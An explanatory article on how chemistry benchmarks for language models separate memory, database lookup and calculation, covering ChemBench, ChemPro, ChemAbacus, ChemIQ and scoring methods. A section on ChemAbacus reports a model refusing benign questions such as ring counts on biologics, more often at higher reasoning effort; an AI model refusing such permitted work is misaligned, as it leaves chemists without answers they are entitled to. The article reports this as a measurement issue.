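# Testing whether language models know chemistry or can look it up and calculate with it

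## What a chemistry question asks of a model

A language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Researchers test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. In chemistry the score is hard to interpret because a model may have given an answer from memory, found the data in a database, or worked the answer out from several pieces of data, and the score is the same in each case.

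Answering the question "How many moles are in 5.0 g of caffeine?" requires knowing that caffeine is the molecule C8H10N4O2, with eight carbon atoms, ten hydrogens, four nitrogens and two oxygens. The mole is the chemist's unit for amount of substance. The calculation also requires caffeine's molar mass, the mass in grams of one mole, which is 194.19 g/mol. Dividing the sample's mass by the molar mass gives 5.0 / 194.19 = 0.0257 mol.

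*Recognition* is identifying the substance or structural feature that a name, formula or structure string refers to. *Retrieval* is getting a fact from an outside source, such as a database or a paper, while answering. A model without an outside source must rely on its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it can state from its training alone. *Computation* is deriving an answer from data by arithmetic or a fixed procedure.

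A model can arrive at 0.0257 in several ways. It may have learned caffeine's molar mass in training and only need to divide. It may look up the molar mass in ChEBI, a database of small molecules at the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which lists it as 194.194. It may calculate the molar mass from the formula by adding up atomic masses, 8 × 12.011 + 10 × 1.008 + 4 × 14.007 + 2 × 15.999 = 194.194. Or the training text may have included the whole exercise and its answer, in which case the model could give the answer without dividing.

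A model can also get the right answer despite a mistake. Caffeine has three methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens), each attached to a nitrogen atom. Isocaffeine has one of the three on a different nitrogen, but the same formula and molar mass. A model that confused the two would fail at recognition and still return 0.0257.

Wrong answers are no easier to diagnose. Suppose a model returns 0.0236 mol. That is the amount in 5.0 g of caffeine monohydrate, a solid with one molecule of water for each molecule of caffeine, which has its own entry in ChEBI and a molar mass of about 212.2 g/mol. The model may have interpreted the question as being about the hydrate, identified caffeine correctly but read the mass from the wrong row of the search results, or found the right mass but divided incorrectly. An answer of 0.0278 mol is just as ambiguous. It would be correct for theobromine, a related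 compound in cocoa with one fewer methyl group, but a model would also get it by omitting one carbon and two hydrogens when adding up the masses in caffeine's formula. Both wrong answers are within 10 per cent of the right one, so a grader that allowed that much error would accept them.

### Names, numbers and structure strings

Recognition is harder than the caffeine example suggests, because one substance has many labels. *InChI, the IUPAC International Chemical Identifier* (Heller, McNaught and colleagues, 2015) divides these labels into those derived from the molecule's structure and those taken from a register.

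A register label has little or no structural information in it, so one has to consult the register to find out what it stands for. Everyday names such as "caffeine" and "water" are register labels. So are the numbers that the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), a division of the American Chemical Society, assigns in sequence to substances as they enter its registry. Caffeine's is 58-08-2. According to CAS, the number has "no chemical significance", though its last digit is a check digit. Multiplying the other digits, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adding the results gives 52, whose last digit matches the check digit, 2. A model can therefore calculate that 58-08-2 is well formed, but it needs memory or retrieval to connect the number with caffeine. Retrieval can also give the wrong answer, since CAS warns that other sources may have attached the wrong number to a compound.

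Anyone who has a molecule's structure can work out its structure-based labels by following rules. Systematic names are the oldest kind; one of caffeine's is 1,3,7-trimethylpurine-2,6-dione. For computers, chemists more often use SMILES, which encodes a molecule's atoms and bonds in a line of text. David Weininger began to develop it in the 1980s. Daylight's *SMILES* page includes some simple examples. Ethanol is `CCO`, two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left for the reader to infer. Acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`, where the parentheses mark a branch and the equals sign a double bond. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons, is `C1CCCCC1`, where the two 1s show where the ring closes.

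One molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, because the writer can start from any atom and go around a ring in either direction. ChEBI lists caffeine as `Cn1c(=O)c2c(ncn2C)n(C)c1=O`, while PubChemLite's *Caffeine* record gives `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C`. Software can convert these variants to one standard, or canonical, form, but Heller and colleagues point out that different programs use different procedures and produce different canonical strings. A benchmark that compared SMILES character by character would mark many correct answers as wrong.

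The International Chemical Identifier (InChI) was meant to end this confusion. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began the project in 2000 so that the same substance would always get the same label under the same settings. The two caffeine records do have the same InChI, which begins `InChI=1S/C8H10N4O2/c1-10-4`.

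The slashes separate layers. The formula follows the prefix, then a layer starting with `c` lists the connections between the atoms, and one starting with `h` gives the positions of the hydrogens. Other molecules need further layers for charge, isotopes, or the arrangement of atoms in space. The InChIKey, a short hashed version, again requires a lookup because the structure cannot be read from it.

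The label used in a question changes what the question tests. A model given caffeine's InChI can read the formula directly and go on to the arithmetic. Given the SMILES string, it must count the atoms and infer the ten hydrogens that the string omits. Given the CAS number, it must have seen the number in training or be able to look it up.

### Databases, toolkits and the agent loop

The largest free source for such lookups is PubChem, a public database at the US National Institutes of Health. *PubChem 2025 update* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it holds 119 million compounds and 322 million substances from more than 1,000 sources. There are more substances because each substance record is what one source deposited, while a compound record stands for one distinct structure. Caffeine, for example, is compound 2519. The CAS registry has over 300 million substances, more than PubChem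 has compounds, but its open part covers only about half a million.

ChEMBL has a narrower purpose. Zdrazil (2025) recounts in *Fifteen years of ChEMBL and its role in cheminformatics and drug discovery* that EMBL-EBI opened it in October 2009 as a curated collection of bioactivity data, which are measurements, mostly from published papers, of what a compound does to a protein or an organism. Release 37, which ChEMBL (2026) announced in May, has nearly three million compounds. For that release, the curators merged about 400 duplicate structures and checked more than 3,000 older ones by hand. Such corrections help chemists but complicate benchmarks, because a question about how many compounds meet some condition may have different right answers in different releases. Some benchmark designers avoid this problem by using a frozen snapshot, a fixed copy of the database.

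RDKit is an open-source code library used for computation on molecules, rather than for retrieval like PubChem and ChEMBL. Given a SMILES string, it can check that the string describes a possible molecule, convert it to a canonical form and calculate the molecular weight. It has no table of boiling points or prices.

A language model can use these resources if somebody connects it to them. An agent is a language model run in a loop where it can call tools and read their results. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems in chemistry, traces the usual pattern to ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions. For the caffeine question, the model might first write that it needs a molar mass and call a name-lookup tool with the word "caffeine". The tool returns compound 2519 and a SMILES string. The model passes the string to RDKit, gets back 194.19,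 sends 5.0 / 194.19 to a calculator and writes out the result. The first call links the name to one definite database entry, which is known as *grounding*. Without tools, search or supplied documents, the same question is a closed-book test.

The loop moves work from the model to the tools, but the model still determines what to look up and what to pass on. Some errors at this stage are obvious. The survey gives the example of a SMILES string with an unpaired ring-closure digit, which RDKit cannot parse, so the work stops until the agent finds the fault and tries again. A well-formed string for the wrong molecule is more troublesome, because RDKit will accept it and return an accurate weight for that molecule instead of the one in the question.

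### Precision, recall and F1

The answer to the caffeine question is a single number. Many other chemistry questions call for a list, and marking a list simply right or wrong is too crude. Suppose a reaction lists five substances, called its components: 4-bromoanisole, phenylboronic acid, potassium carbonate, a palladium catalyst and toluene as the solvent. A model asked to name them gives four: 4-bromoanisole, phenylboronic acid, the palladium catalyst and sodium carbonate.

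*Precision* is the share of the items the model gave that are correct, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the correct items that the model gave, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. (Recall in this sense has nothing to do with remembering, for which "memory" is the safer word.) F1 combines the two into one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which in this case is 0.90 / 1.35, or 0.67. The formula is a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average does, so a model cannot make up for very poor recall with perfect precision. Other lists for the same reaction would score as follows.

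| Model's list | Items given | Items correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four items, one wrong | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Two items, both right | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Ten items, five wrong | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The list of four and the list of ten have the same F1, although the first leaves out two components and the second adds five that do not belong. Careful reports therefore give precision and recall as well as F1. The ChEMBL team, for example, reports precision of about 0.93, recall of about 0.95 and F1 of about 0.94 for a model that picks out experimental methods from descriptions of laboratory tests.

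Grading a list also requires recognizing when a name and a formula refer to the same compound. If the answer key has "potassium carbonate" and the model writes K2CO3, a program that compares only the characters will mark a correct item wrong, which makes both precision and recall too low.

### One score for several abilities

A single exam mark can hide much more than an F1 score, which can hide the difference between omission and invention. *Beyond Chemical QA*, a paper by Li, Cao and colleagues for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, criticises existing benchmarks because they "conflate reasoning, knowledge recall, and numerical computation" in single "exam-style" metrics. It gives the example of a question that requires a model to calculate a reaction's yield and remember the reagents' properties at the same time. A good mark might then come from a sound analysis of the reaction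 or from memorised facts such as the boiling points of solvents. ("Reasoning" here is wider than computation and includes judging how a reaction will proceed.) The paper argues that this ambiguity makes targeted improvements harder, since developers cannot see which ability fell short. It adds that a combined mark is poorly suited to drug discovery, where designing a molecule and checking that someone can make it are separate jobs.

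ChemCoTBench breaks problems into small operations on SMILES strings, such as adding or deleting a group of atoms, so that a grader can check intermediate steps. *From Answers to States* (2026) presents a successor that scores the steps separately from the final answer. *ChemArgus* (October 2026) includes only problems that can distinguish reasoning from memory of facts.

The mixed score is still useful. A chemist who wants the number of moles needs every part to be right, and the share of fully correct answers is a fair estimate of how often that will happen. But when the score is too low, it doesn't show which part to spend money on improving.

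Two hypothetical models both score 73 per cent on questions like the one about caffeine. Model A always identifies the substance and divides correctly, but has the right molar mass only 73 per cent of the time. Model B gets each of the three parts right 90 per cent of the time, so if its errors are independent, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. A database lookup that never fails would raise Model A to 100 per cent and Model B to 81. Adding a perfect calculator would raise Model B to 90. The remaining 10 points are lost to misidentified substances, and neither tool can recover them because a search under the wrong name returns the wrong substance's data. Model A's owner therefore needs only a database connection, and PubChem is free. Model B's owner would benefit from both tools but would also need a model that is better at identifying substances. The score of 73 alone doesn't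 show which of these improvements a model needs.

Real tools help less than these imaginary ones because a model can fail to call them, call them incorrectly or misread their output. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) found that access to tools was necessary but not sufficient for working out what a reaction costs.

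## Testing remembered chemical facts

A closed-book test is the obvious way to measure how much chemistry a model remembers, though the score also depends on recognition and computation. Many closed-book tests are multiple choice, so a model can recognize the right answer without recalling it.

### ChemBench

A widely used example is ChemBench, a set of 2,788 questions that Mirza, Alampara and colleagues presented in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (*Nature Chemistry*, 2025). The team wrote 1,039 by hand or took them from exams, exercise sheets and question banks, and generated the other 1,749 semi-automatically, partly from chemical databases. At least two scientists besides the original curator reviewed each question. The version in Inspect Evals, a UK government code library, leaves out two duplicate questions.

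Annotators labelled every question with one or more skills it requires. A question needs *calculation* if a person would use a calculator to answer it, as with the moles of caffeine. It needs *knowledge* if the answer depends on non-trivial facts. The paper's example is the coded hazard and precautionary statements on chemical labels. One that applies to caffeine is H302, "harmful if swallowed", which nobody can work out from the formula. A question needs *reasoning* if the answer takes several steps, such as deducing which ions are in a sample from a description of laboratory observations.

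The fourth label, *intuition*, is for questions about chemists' preferences. Other researchers had shown 35 medicinal chemists pairs of molecules and asked which molecule in each pair they would rather pursue early in the search for a drug. ChemBench includes 1,000 of these pairs, and the model has to pick the molecule the chemist picked.

The team also needed people to take the test because, as the head of the research group recalls in *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, nobody could say whether 20, 50 or 80 per cent was a good score. Nineteen chemists answered questions from ChemBench-Mini, a subset of 236 questions that covers topics and skills more evenly than the full set and has no intuition questions. Of the sixteen "experts" who described their training, thirteen were doctoral students with a master's degree, two had gone beyond a first postdoctoral post and one had a bachelor's degree.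 On part of the subset they could use tools, including web search and the drawing program ChemDraw, but they could not consult other people or language models. They saw each molecule as a drawing, whereas the models got a SMILES string.

The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best human, and many other models beat the human average. Many models did well on general and technical chemistry but badly on analytical chemistry and on toxicity and safety. One analytical chemistry task was to predict how many signals a molecule gives in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which depends on how many of its atoms are equivalent by symmetry. On that task o1-preview got 22 per cent right.

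On a sample of safety questions from the certification exam for Germany's Chemical Prohibition Ordinance, GPT-4 got 71 per cent right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61 per cent and the human experts 3 per cent. The experts scored below what guessing would give on ordinary four-option questions. The marking probably contributed, because ChemBench counts a partly correct answer as wrong, which lowers scores when a question has several correct options. The models could pass this exam and still do poorly on chemical safety as a whole. Mirza and colleagues conclude that success on textbook questions and question banks does not necessarily carry over to questions that need more reasoning or differ more from the training text.

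The models were notably weak at two of the four skills, intuition and knowledge. On intuition, they were often no better than chance. On knowledge-heavy questions, they had not memorised the relevant facts, and PaperQA2, an agent that searches the scientific literature, did not fix this. The paper's explanation is that the missing facts are probably hard to find in papers and easier to find in specialised databases, such as PubChem and Gestis, a German database of hazardous substances. The human volunteers had used such databases for the same questions. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require connecting a model to those databases and repeating the questions.

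Wrong answers would matter less if a model's stated confidence showed which ones to doubt. The team asked several leading models to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could answer each question correctly. For most models, the share of correct answers did not rise consistently with the rating. On questions about the safety profile of compounds, GPT-4 gave a rating of 1 to the one question it got right and an average of 4 to the six it got wrong, though seven questions are too few to prove much by themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were better on average, but on questions about hazard pictograms they were barely higher for right answers (2.0) than for wrong ones (1.83).

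### Scores since then

Those results describe models from 2024 and are out of date. Small models that anyone can download have since scored respectably. The model card for *Intern S1 mini* lists ChemBench scores of 76.5 for that model, 66.8 for MiMo-VL-7B, 61.1 for Qwen3-8B and 56.2 for GLM-4.1V. A model that guessed at the 1,000 preference pairs and got everything else right would score (1,788 + 500) / 2,788, or 82 per cent. If the model card's figures cover the full set, 76.5 is only about 6 points below that.

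*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), Shanghai AI Laboratory's August report, compares large models on 25 scientific and general benchmarks, which no longer include ChemBench. *ScienceArena* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.95 points out of 60 on the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, well above the gold medal threshold but below the human winner's 57.1. The model averaged 86.3 per cent of full marks across the paper's chemistry contests. *FrontierScience* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 without web browsing on physics, chemistry and biology together. The model scored 77 per cent on olympiad-style questions and 25 per cent on research problems. Neither score measures memory alone, because typical failures included faulty logic and miscalculation as well as factual errors and a poor grasp of niche concepts.

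*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing recall alone. Alongside a harder set built to resist search, it includes 50 single-step, open-ended questions whose answers are in standard databases. Ten models were tested on these, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, got about 90 per cent of the questions about properties right, and the others about 76 per cent. Accuracy was much lower when the models had to give a substance's structure from its common name, either as a systematic name (44.5 to 78.8 per cent, depending on the model) or in SMILES notation (29.4 to 56.6 per cent). There were only 20 property questions, but the gap is large.

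### Memory, reasoning and elimination

A skill label records how an annotator expects a person to solve the question, but a model trained on that question can skip the steps. ChemBench includes a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that lets developers filter the benchmark's files out of their training data. The string doesn't help them filter out copies of exam questions that were already on the web before the team collected them.

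Mirza and colleagues found indirect evidence, from 2024 models, that models may not work out answers from a molecule's structure. If they did, they should do worse on more complicated molecules, but performance did not correlate with measures of complexity. The paper suggests that models may instead rely on how close a molecule is to those in the training data. The labelling problem has persisted. Hu and colleagues classify their 20 property questions as "structure-property reasoning" while noting that anyone can look the answers up. A model may therefore score 90 per cent on such questions with little reasoning.

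A model can also answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating the wrong options. Of ChemBench's questions, 2,544, or 91 per cent, are multiple choice. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) examined one that asks for the SMILES string of a molecule with a long systematic name. The name includes a chlorophenyl group, a pyrrole ring and a cyclohexyl group attached to a malonamide core. In its reasoning summary, OpenAI's o3-mini rejected option A because it contained an ester and other unrelated groups, and option B because it contained a methoxybenzene and a sulfonamide. It then chose an option with the right pieces, without having to work out how they connect. A model could answer this way and still be unable to write the string itself, so Runcie and colleagues used only short-answer questions in their benchmark, ChemIQ.

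Even a little elimination changes what a score means. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among *n* options for the rest, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / n

If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, a score of 70 per cent on questions with four options implies that it knows 60 per cent of the answers. If it can rule out two wrong options before guessing, the same score implies that it knows only 40 per cent.

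In benchmarks that use both formats, models score higher on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones, as expected. *RxnOptBench* (2026) asks models to choose the best conditions for a reaction. The highest accuracy was 36.8 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 16.1 per cent on fill-in-the-blank questions, although the fill-in-the-blank format also allows many more combinations. General knowledge tests show a similar gap. *Intern-S2-Preview* includes results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and SimpleQA-Verified, a closed-book test of 1,000 short factual questions.

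| Model | MMLU-Pro | SimpleQA-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 43.3 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 89.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2 | 64.3 |

The four models' scores fall within three points of each other on the multiple-choice test but spread across 32 points on SimpleQA-Verified. The format is only part of the reason, since the questions differ too. SimpleQA-Verified also separates wrong answers from questions not attempted, so a low score may partly reflect a model declining to answer when its confidence is low.

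### ChemPro and numerical answers

*ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) mixes multiple-choice questions with numerical ones, which a model can't answer by eliminating options. The stated total is 4,100 questions, though the section counts add up to 4,110. The Easy section comes from online quizzes, Medium from India's national textbooks for grades 9 and 10, and Challenging from those for grades 11 and 12. Difficult, which has more than half of the questions, comes from the 2020 to 2024 papers of JEE Main, an Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges.

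Baranwal and Vyas score the numerical answers in two ways. Exact match requires the right number, as an integer or rounded to two decimal places. Tolerance scoring accepts an answer *ŷ* for a correct value *y* if

|ŷ − y| ≤ 0.1 × (|y| + |ŷ|) / 2

which means that the two may differ by up to a tenth of their average. The paper treats the tolerance score as a sign of conceptual understanding and exact match as a sign of computational precision. The caffeine question shows why that division is too neat. With the answer in millimoles, four possible responses would fare as follows.

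| Molar mass used (g/mol) | Answer (mmol) | Exact match | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194.19, caffeine | 25.75 | right | right |
| 194, caffeine, rounded early | 25.77 | wrong | right |
| 212.2, caffeine monohydrate | 23.56 | wrong | right |
| 180.2, theobromine | 27.75 | wrong | right |

Tolerance scoring accepts the harmless rounding, but it also accepts two answers for the wrong substance. Exact-match scoring rejects all three, so it penalizes habitual rounding as much as failing to recognize the substance.

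An exact match is always within tolerance, so the tolerance score can't be lower than the exact-match score. It still falls steeply as the questions get harder. The average drops from 87.0 per cent on Easy to 45.5 on Difficult in organic chemistry, and from 79.3 to 52.3 in physical chemistry. On multiple choice, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 97, 99, 85 and 76 per cent on the four sections, in order. Most of these scores, like ChemBench's, come from models that newer ones have replaced.

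Accuracy fell by 13 points on average between the Challenging and Difficult sections, although both follow the same syllabus. Baranwal and Vyas attribute this drop to how the exam questions combine steps, conversions and conditions. If they are right, missing facts are not the main obstacle. Their test of ChemCrow, which gives GPT-4o a set of chemistry tools, is consistent with this. ChemCrow scored 68 per cent on the Difficult multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o alone scored 71. Peking University reports that leading models tested on its SUPERChem benchmark also had the foundational knowledge but struggled with higher-order reasoning. Textbook exercises may also be easier to remember than exam questions. Baranwal and Vyas checked only GPT-4o for signs of memorised questions, and found possible exposure in about 8 per cent.

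Some of ChemPro's low scores probably have little to do with chemistry. Qwen3-8B scored 13.8 per cent on the Difficult multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score about 25. The most likely explanation is that the grading program often failed to find an answer in the model's output. Runcie and colleagues had that problem with DeepSeek R1, whose score on their benchmark rose from 24 to 50 per cent once they used a better program to extract its answers.

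The answer key can also be wrong. One ChemPro question asks for the moles of electrons in 2 moles of fluoride ions, and the key gives 2.0. A fluoride ion has ten electrons, so the answer should be 20. The key seems to count only the one electron each ion gained. The model answered 1.2044 × 10²⁴, the number of particles in 2 moles, which is the same amount as the key's answer but expressed as a number of electrons instead of moles.

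Another of the paper's examples asks which of osmium, lead, helium and mercury has the lowest specific heat capacity, the heat needed to warm one gram by one degree. The answer key gives lead, but the model chose osmium. Baranwal and Vyas attribute the error to incomplete knowledge, because many websites give 0.13 J/g·K for both metals and the more precise value for lead is 0.128. But the question doesn't test only memory, because a model could calculate the answer without knowing either value. By the Dulong–Petit rule, a mole of most solid elements takes about 25 joules to warm by one degree. Dividing by the atomic masses gives 0.121 for lead and 0.131 for osmium.

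### Facts that a chemist would look up

In response to ChemBench's main finding, Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* asks whether the models are really better chemists. The answer depends partly on whether remembering data counts as knowing chemistry.

One argument against testing memory is that chemists don't learn hazard codes by heart. The volunteers in the ChemBench study looked such things up, so a model that can't recall a code is failing at something a competent chemist wouldn't attempt without a source. The gap may also be easy to close by connecting the model to a database. Memorised data can also go out of date. After ChEMBL's curators correct a structure, a model trained on the old record still has the old structure. And if models do well on chemistry students' exams, the fault may be in the exams. *Behind the ChemBench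 Paper* asks what purpose such questions serve if AI can solve them so easily.

However, many people use models without a database. Mirza and colleagues mention students preparing experiments and members of the public asking whether a chemical is safe, for whom a wrong answer could be harmful. Memory is also useful to a model that has tools. For example, a model that remembers caffeine's molar mass as roughly 194 g/mol has a reason to question a search result of 212 that it would otherwise pass on. A model also needs some knowledge of the field to choose where to look. PaperQA2 could search only papers, which were apparently the wrong place to find the facts needed for ChemBench's questions.

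Each argument holds for a different kind of fact. A hazard code or a molar mass to two decimal places is easy to look up, so failing to remember one is weak evidence about how well a model knows chemistry. Knowing that acids react with carbonates, or that a hydrate weighs more than the dry compound, matters more because a chemist relies on such facts at every step and would rarely think to search for them. A closed-book score that averages over both kinds is hard to interpret, and ChemBench's *knowledge* label does not separate them.

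For a model with tools, it is more useful to measure whether it can recognize when it lacks a fact. A confidence rating of 1 out of 5 is a reason to look the fact up in a database. GPT-4 gave its six wrong answers about safety an average confidence of 4, so it would have had little reason to check them.

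## Reading structures and calculating without tools

A hazard code has to come from memory or a source, but anyone who has a molecule's structure can work out its weight, its number of rings or how many hydrogen bonds it can form. Several benchmarks consist of questions about properties like these, which give the model a structure, usually as a SMILES string, and allow no tools. Software such as RDKit can calculate the correct answers, so designers can write any number of new questions about molecules that no exam has used.

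The model still needs to recall the rules of the notation, the atomic masses and, for a few properties, tables of numbers. But it uses the same facts for every molecule, so a missing fact about one substance can't explain a wrong answer.

### One string by hand

*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) includes the string `NC(=O)c1cccnc1` among its illustrations. The string stands for nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3. From left to right, it has a nitrogen, a carbon with a double-bonded oxygen on a branch, and six atoms written in lower case because they are aromatic. The two 1s join the first and last of these six, so the molecule has one ring, made of five carbons and a nitrogen.

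The missing hydrogens follow from the number of bonds each atom normally forms. The first nitrogen forms three bonds but the string shows only one, so it has two hydrogens. The ring carbon next to the C=O group already has four bonds, and the other four ring carbons have one hydrogen each. The total is six hydrogens, so the formula is C6H6N2O.

*Back to Basics* (2026) defines the number of hydrogen-bond donors as the number of groups that can donate a hydrogen to form such a bond. By this definition, nicotinamide has one donor, its NH2 group. A chemist who counted N–H bonds instead would get two. RDKit has a function for each convention.

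Up to this point the work is recognition, apart from some counting. The molecular weight is arithmetic:

6 × 12.011 + 6 × 1.008 + 2 × 14.007 + 15.999 = 122.127

A wrong weight can come from either stage. Leaving out the hydrogens gives 116.08, even if the model adds correctly. Misreading the ring's `n` as a `c` gives benzamide, which weighs 121.14. That is only 0.8 per cent too low, so a grader that allowed a 1 per cent error would accept it.

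### ChemAbacus

In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) do allow a 1 per cent error for molecular weight. Their company, onepot AI, is building an automated laboratory for making small molecules. ChemAbacus, the part of its benchmark suite that tests work on structures without tools, has 800 questions, each about one molecule given as a SMILES string. One hundred ask which functional groups from a list the molecule contains. The other 700 cover seven numerical properties equally: molecular weight, rings, rotatable bonds, hydrogen-bond donors, hydrogen-bond acceptors, TPSA and LogP.

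Topological polar surface area (TPSA) estimates how much of a molecule's surface belongs to polar atoms. The method assigns each polar atom a value based on its surroundings and adds up the values. For nicotinamide, the values are 26.02 for the NH2 nitrogen, 17.07 for the oxygen and 12.89 for the ring nitrogen, which total 55.98 square ångströms. LogP describes how a substance divides between octanol, an oily alcohol, and water. ChemAbacus estimates it with Crippen's method, which also adds up a contribution for each atom.

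The molecules come from ChEMBL. For each property, they fall into five groups of equal size: small, medium-sized and large drug-like molecules, biologics, and molecules that Wang and colleagues chose as especially hard for that property. RDKit calculates most of the correct answers, and custom search patterns supply some others. Counts must be exact, but TPSA may be off by 5 square ångströms and LogP by 1. For functional groups, the score is the overlap between the model's list and the correct one.

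Thirteen models took the test. Claude Opus 5 averaged 95.9 per cent at high reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model work longer before answering, and GPT-5.5 averaged 92.5. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 48.8 at low effort. At least one model scored 100 on molecular weight, rings, TPSA and donors.

Wang and colleagues also compare the three properties that need real arithmetic (molecular weight, TPSA and LogP) with the lighter ones. Averaging their scores by property gives these figures, in per cent:

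| Model | Heavy, low effort | Light, low effort | Heavy, high effort | Light, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, with fallback | 85.0 | 93.2 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.7 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| GPT-Rosalind | 75.7 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 93.7 | 91.8 |

("Fallback" means Opus 5 answered the questions Fable 5 refused.) With more effort, the gap nearly closes for the two Claude models and shrinks for GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model with restricted access. GPT-5.5 had almost no gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that models with a large gap may know the chemistry but be unable to do the arithmetic.

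The scores for single properties complicate that explanation. At high effort, Opus 5 got 100 per cent on molecular weight, 99 on TPSA and 87 on LogP, although all three require adding up a long list of numbers and LogP has a generous tolerance. The difference more likely comes from how much the model has to remember. A molecular weight needs the masses of a few elements, while Crippen's method needs a long table of atom types and their contributions.

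Some of the light questions were also hard for strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64, 66 and 65 per cent on donors at low, medium and high effort, but between 91 and 95 on acceptors and 100 on rings. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, got at least 98 on donors. A model that reads strings this well is unlikely to overlook a third of the N–H and O–H groups. It may instead be counting bonds where the answer key counts groups, which would give two rather than one for nicotinamide. Its individual answers would show whether it is doing this. If so, the score of 65 measures agreement on a definition, and more reasoning would not raise it.

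### Refusals counted as wrong answers

Claude Fable 5 refused to answer some ChemAbacus questions, and refused more the longer it reasoned. Wang and colleagues therefore report two scores for it, one that counts refusals as wrong and one in which Opus 5 answers the questions Fable 5 refused. A third score, for only the questions Fable 5 answered itself, can be calculated from their figures.

| Effort | Refused, of 800 | Refusals wrong | Opus 5 takes over | Answered only |
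|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 85.8 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| Medium | 60 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| High | 75 | 87.5 | 96.4 | 96.6 |

Under strict scoring, extra effort seems to add less than two points, because the growing number of refusals hides most of the improvement. On some questions it seems to lower the score. Fable 5's strict score for counting rings falls from 91 to 89 to 84 per cent as effort increases, while its score with the fallback rises from 99 to 100 and stays there. Most of the refusals concerned biologics, where the strict score falls from 66 to 60 while the fallback score rises from 86 to 95. Someone who saw only the strict scores might conclude that the model has trouble reading large molecules.

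Opus 5 got about 71 of the 75 refused questions right at high effort, so they were not especially difficult. The kind of molecule probably triggered the refusals. In another part of the suite, which asks models how to make a substance, Fable 5 at high effort refused the requests for every peptide on a list of designer drugs and enhancement compounds.

The strict score is the right one for choosing a model to use, because a chemist who needs the ring count gets nothing from a refusal. The answered-only score is better for finding out whether the model can count rings, provided the refused questions are no harder than the rest. The fallback score measures the performance of a pair of models. Agents also sometimes return no answer, often for reasons unrelated to safety, such as running out of steps.

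### Reading the string and applying the rule

Models have only recently scored above 90 per cent on such questions. ChemIQ, the short-answer benchmark by Runcie and colleagues, has 816 computer-generated questions in eight categories. In 2025, the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 got 50 to 57 per cent of them right at their highest settings, while models without reasoning got 3 to 7 per cent.

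Even counting carbons was hard for GPT-4o, which got the number in a SMILES string right 4 per cent of the time. o3-mini got it right 70 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on reasoning effort. Another task was to count the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms. In nicotinamide, following the string from the oxygen to the ring nitrogen takes six bonds. The shortest path takes four, because the two 1s in the string mark a bond that closes the ring, and a model that reads the string as a plain sequence of letters will miss that bond. With the strings in canonical form, GPT-4o got 11 per cent of these questions right and o3-mini at high effort got 89 per cent.

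The reasoning models did best in the category with the most arithmetic. They saw invented scores for seven molecules that shared a core but had different halogen atoms at three positions, and had to predict the score of an eighth. Each halogen adds a fixed amount at each position, so the task requires solving a set of simple equations. All the reasoning models got 95 to 100 per cent, which suggests that calculation was a smaller obstacle for them than reading the molecule.

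That obstacle has since shrunk. *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a Blopig post by the ChemIQ team, reports that GPT-5 was "essentially perfect" at counting carbons and rings and at the equations, and scored 99 per cent on finding shortest paths.

A low score on a counting question can mean that the model misread the string or misapplied the counting rule. Changing the notation helps to distinguish these errors, because the rule stays the same. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, gave 16 models the same molecules in nine notations. One of them, Chemical Markup Language (CML), lists every atom and bond explicitly. On counts of donors and acceptors, switching from SMILES to CML raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 30 to 79 per cent, and GPT-5.4-Mini's from 81 to 98. Most of their errors with SMILES therefore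 came from misreading the string. For 12 of the 16 models, InChI was the best notation for counting atoms or tied for best, probably because a model can copy the answer from the formula at the start of the string instead of counting.

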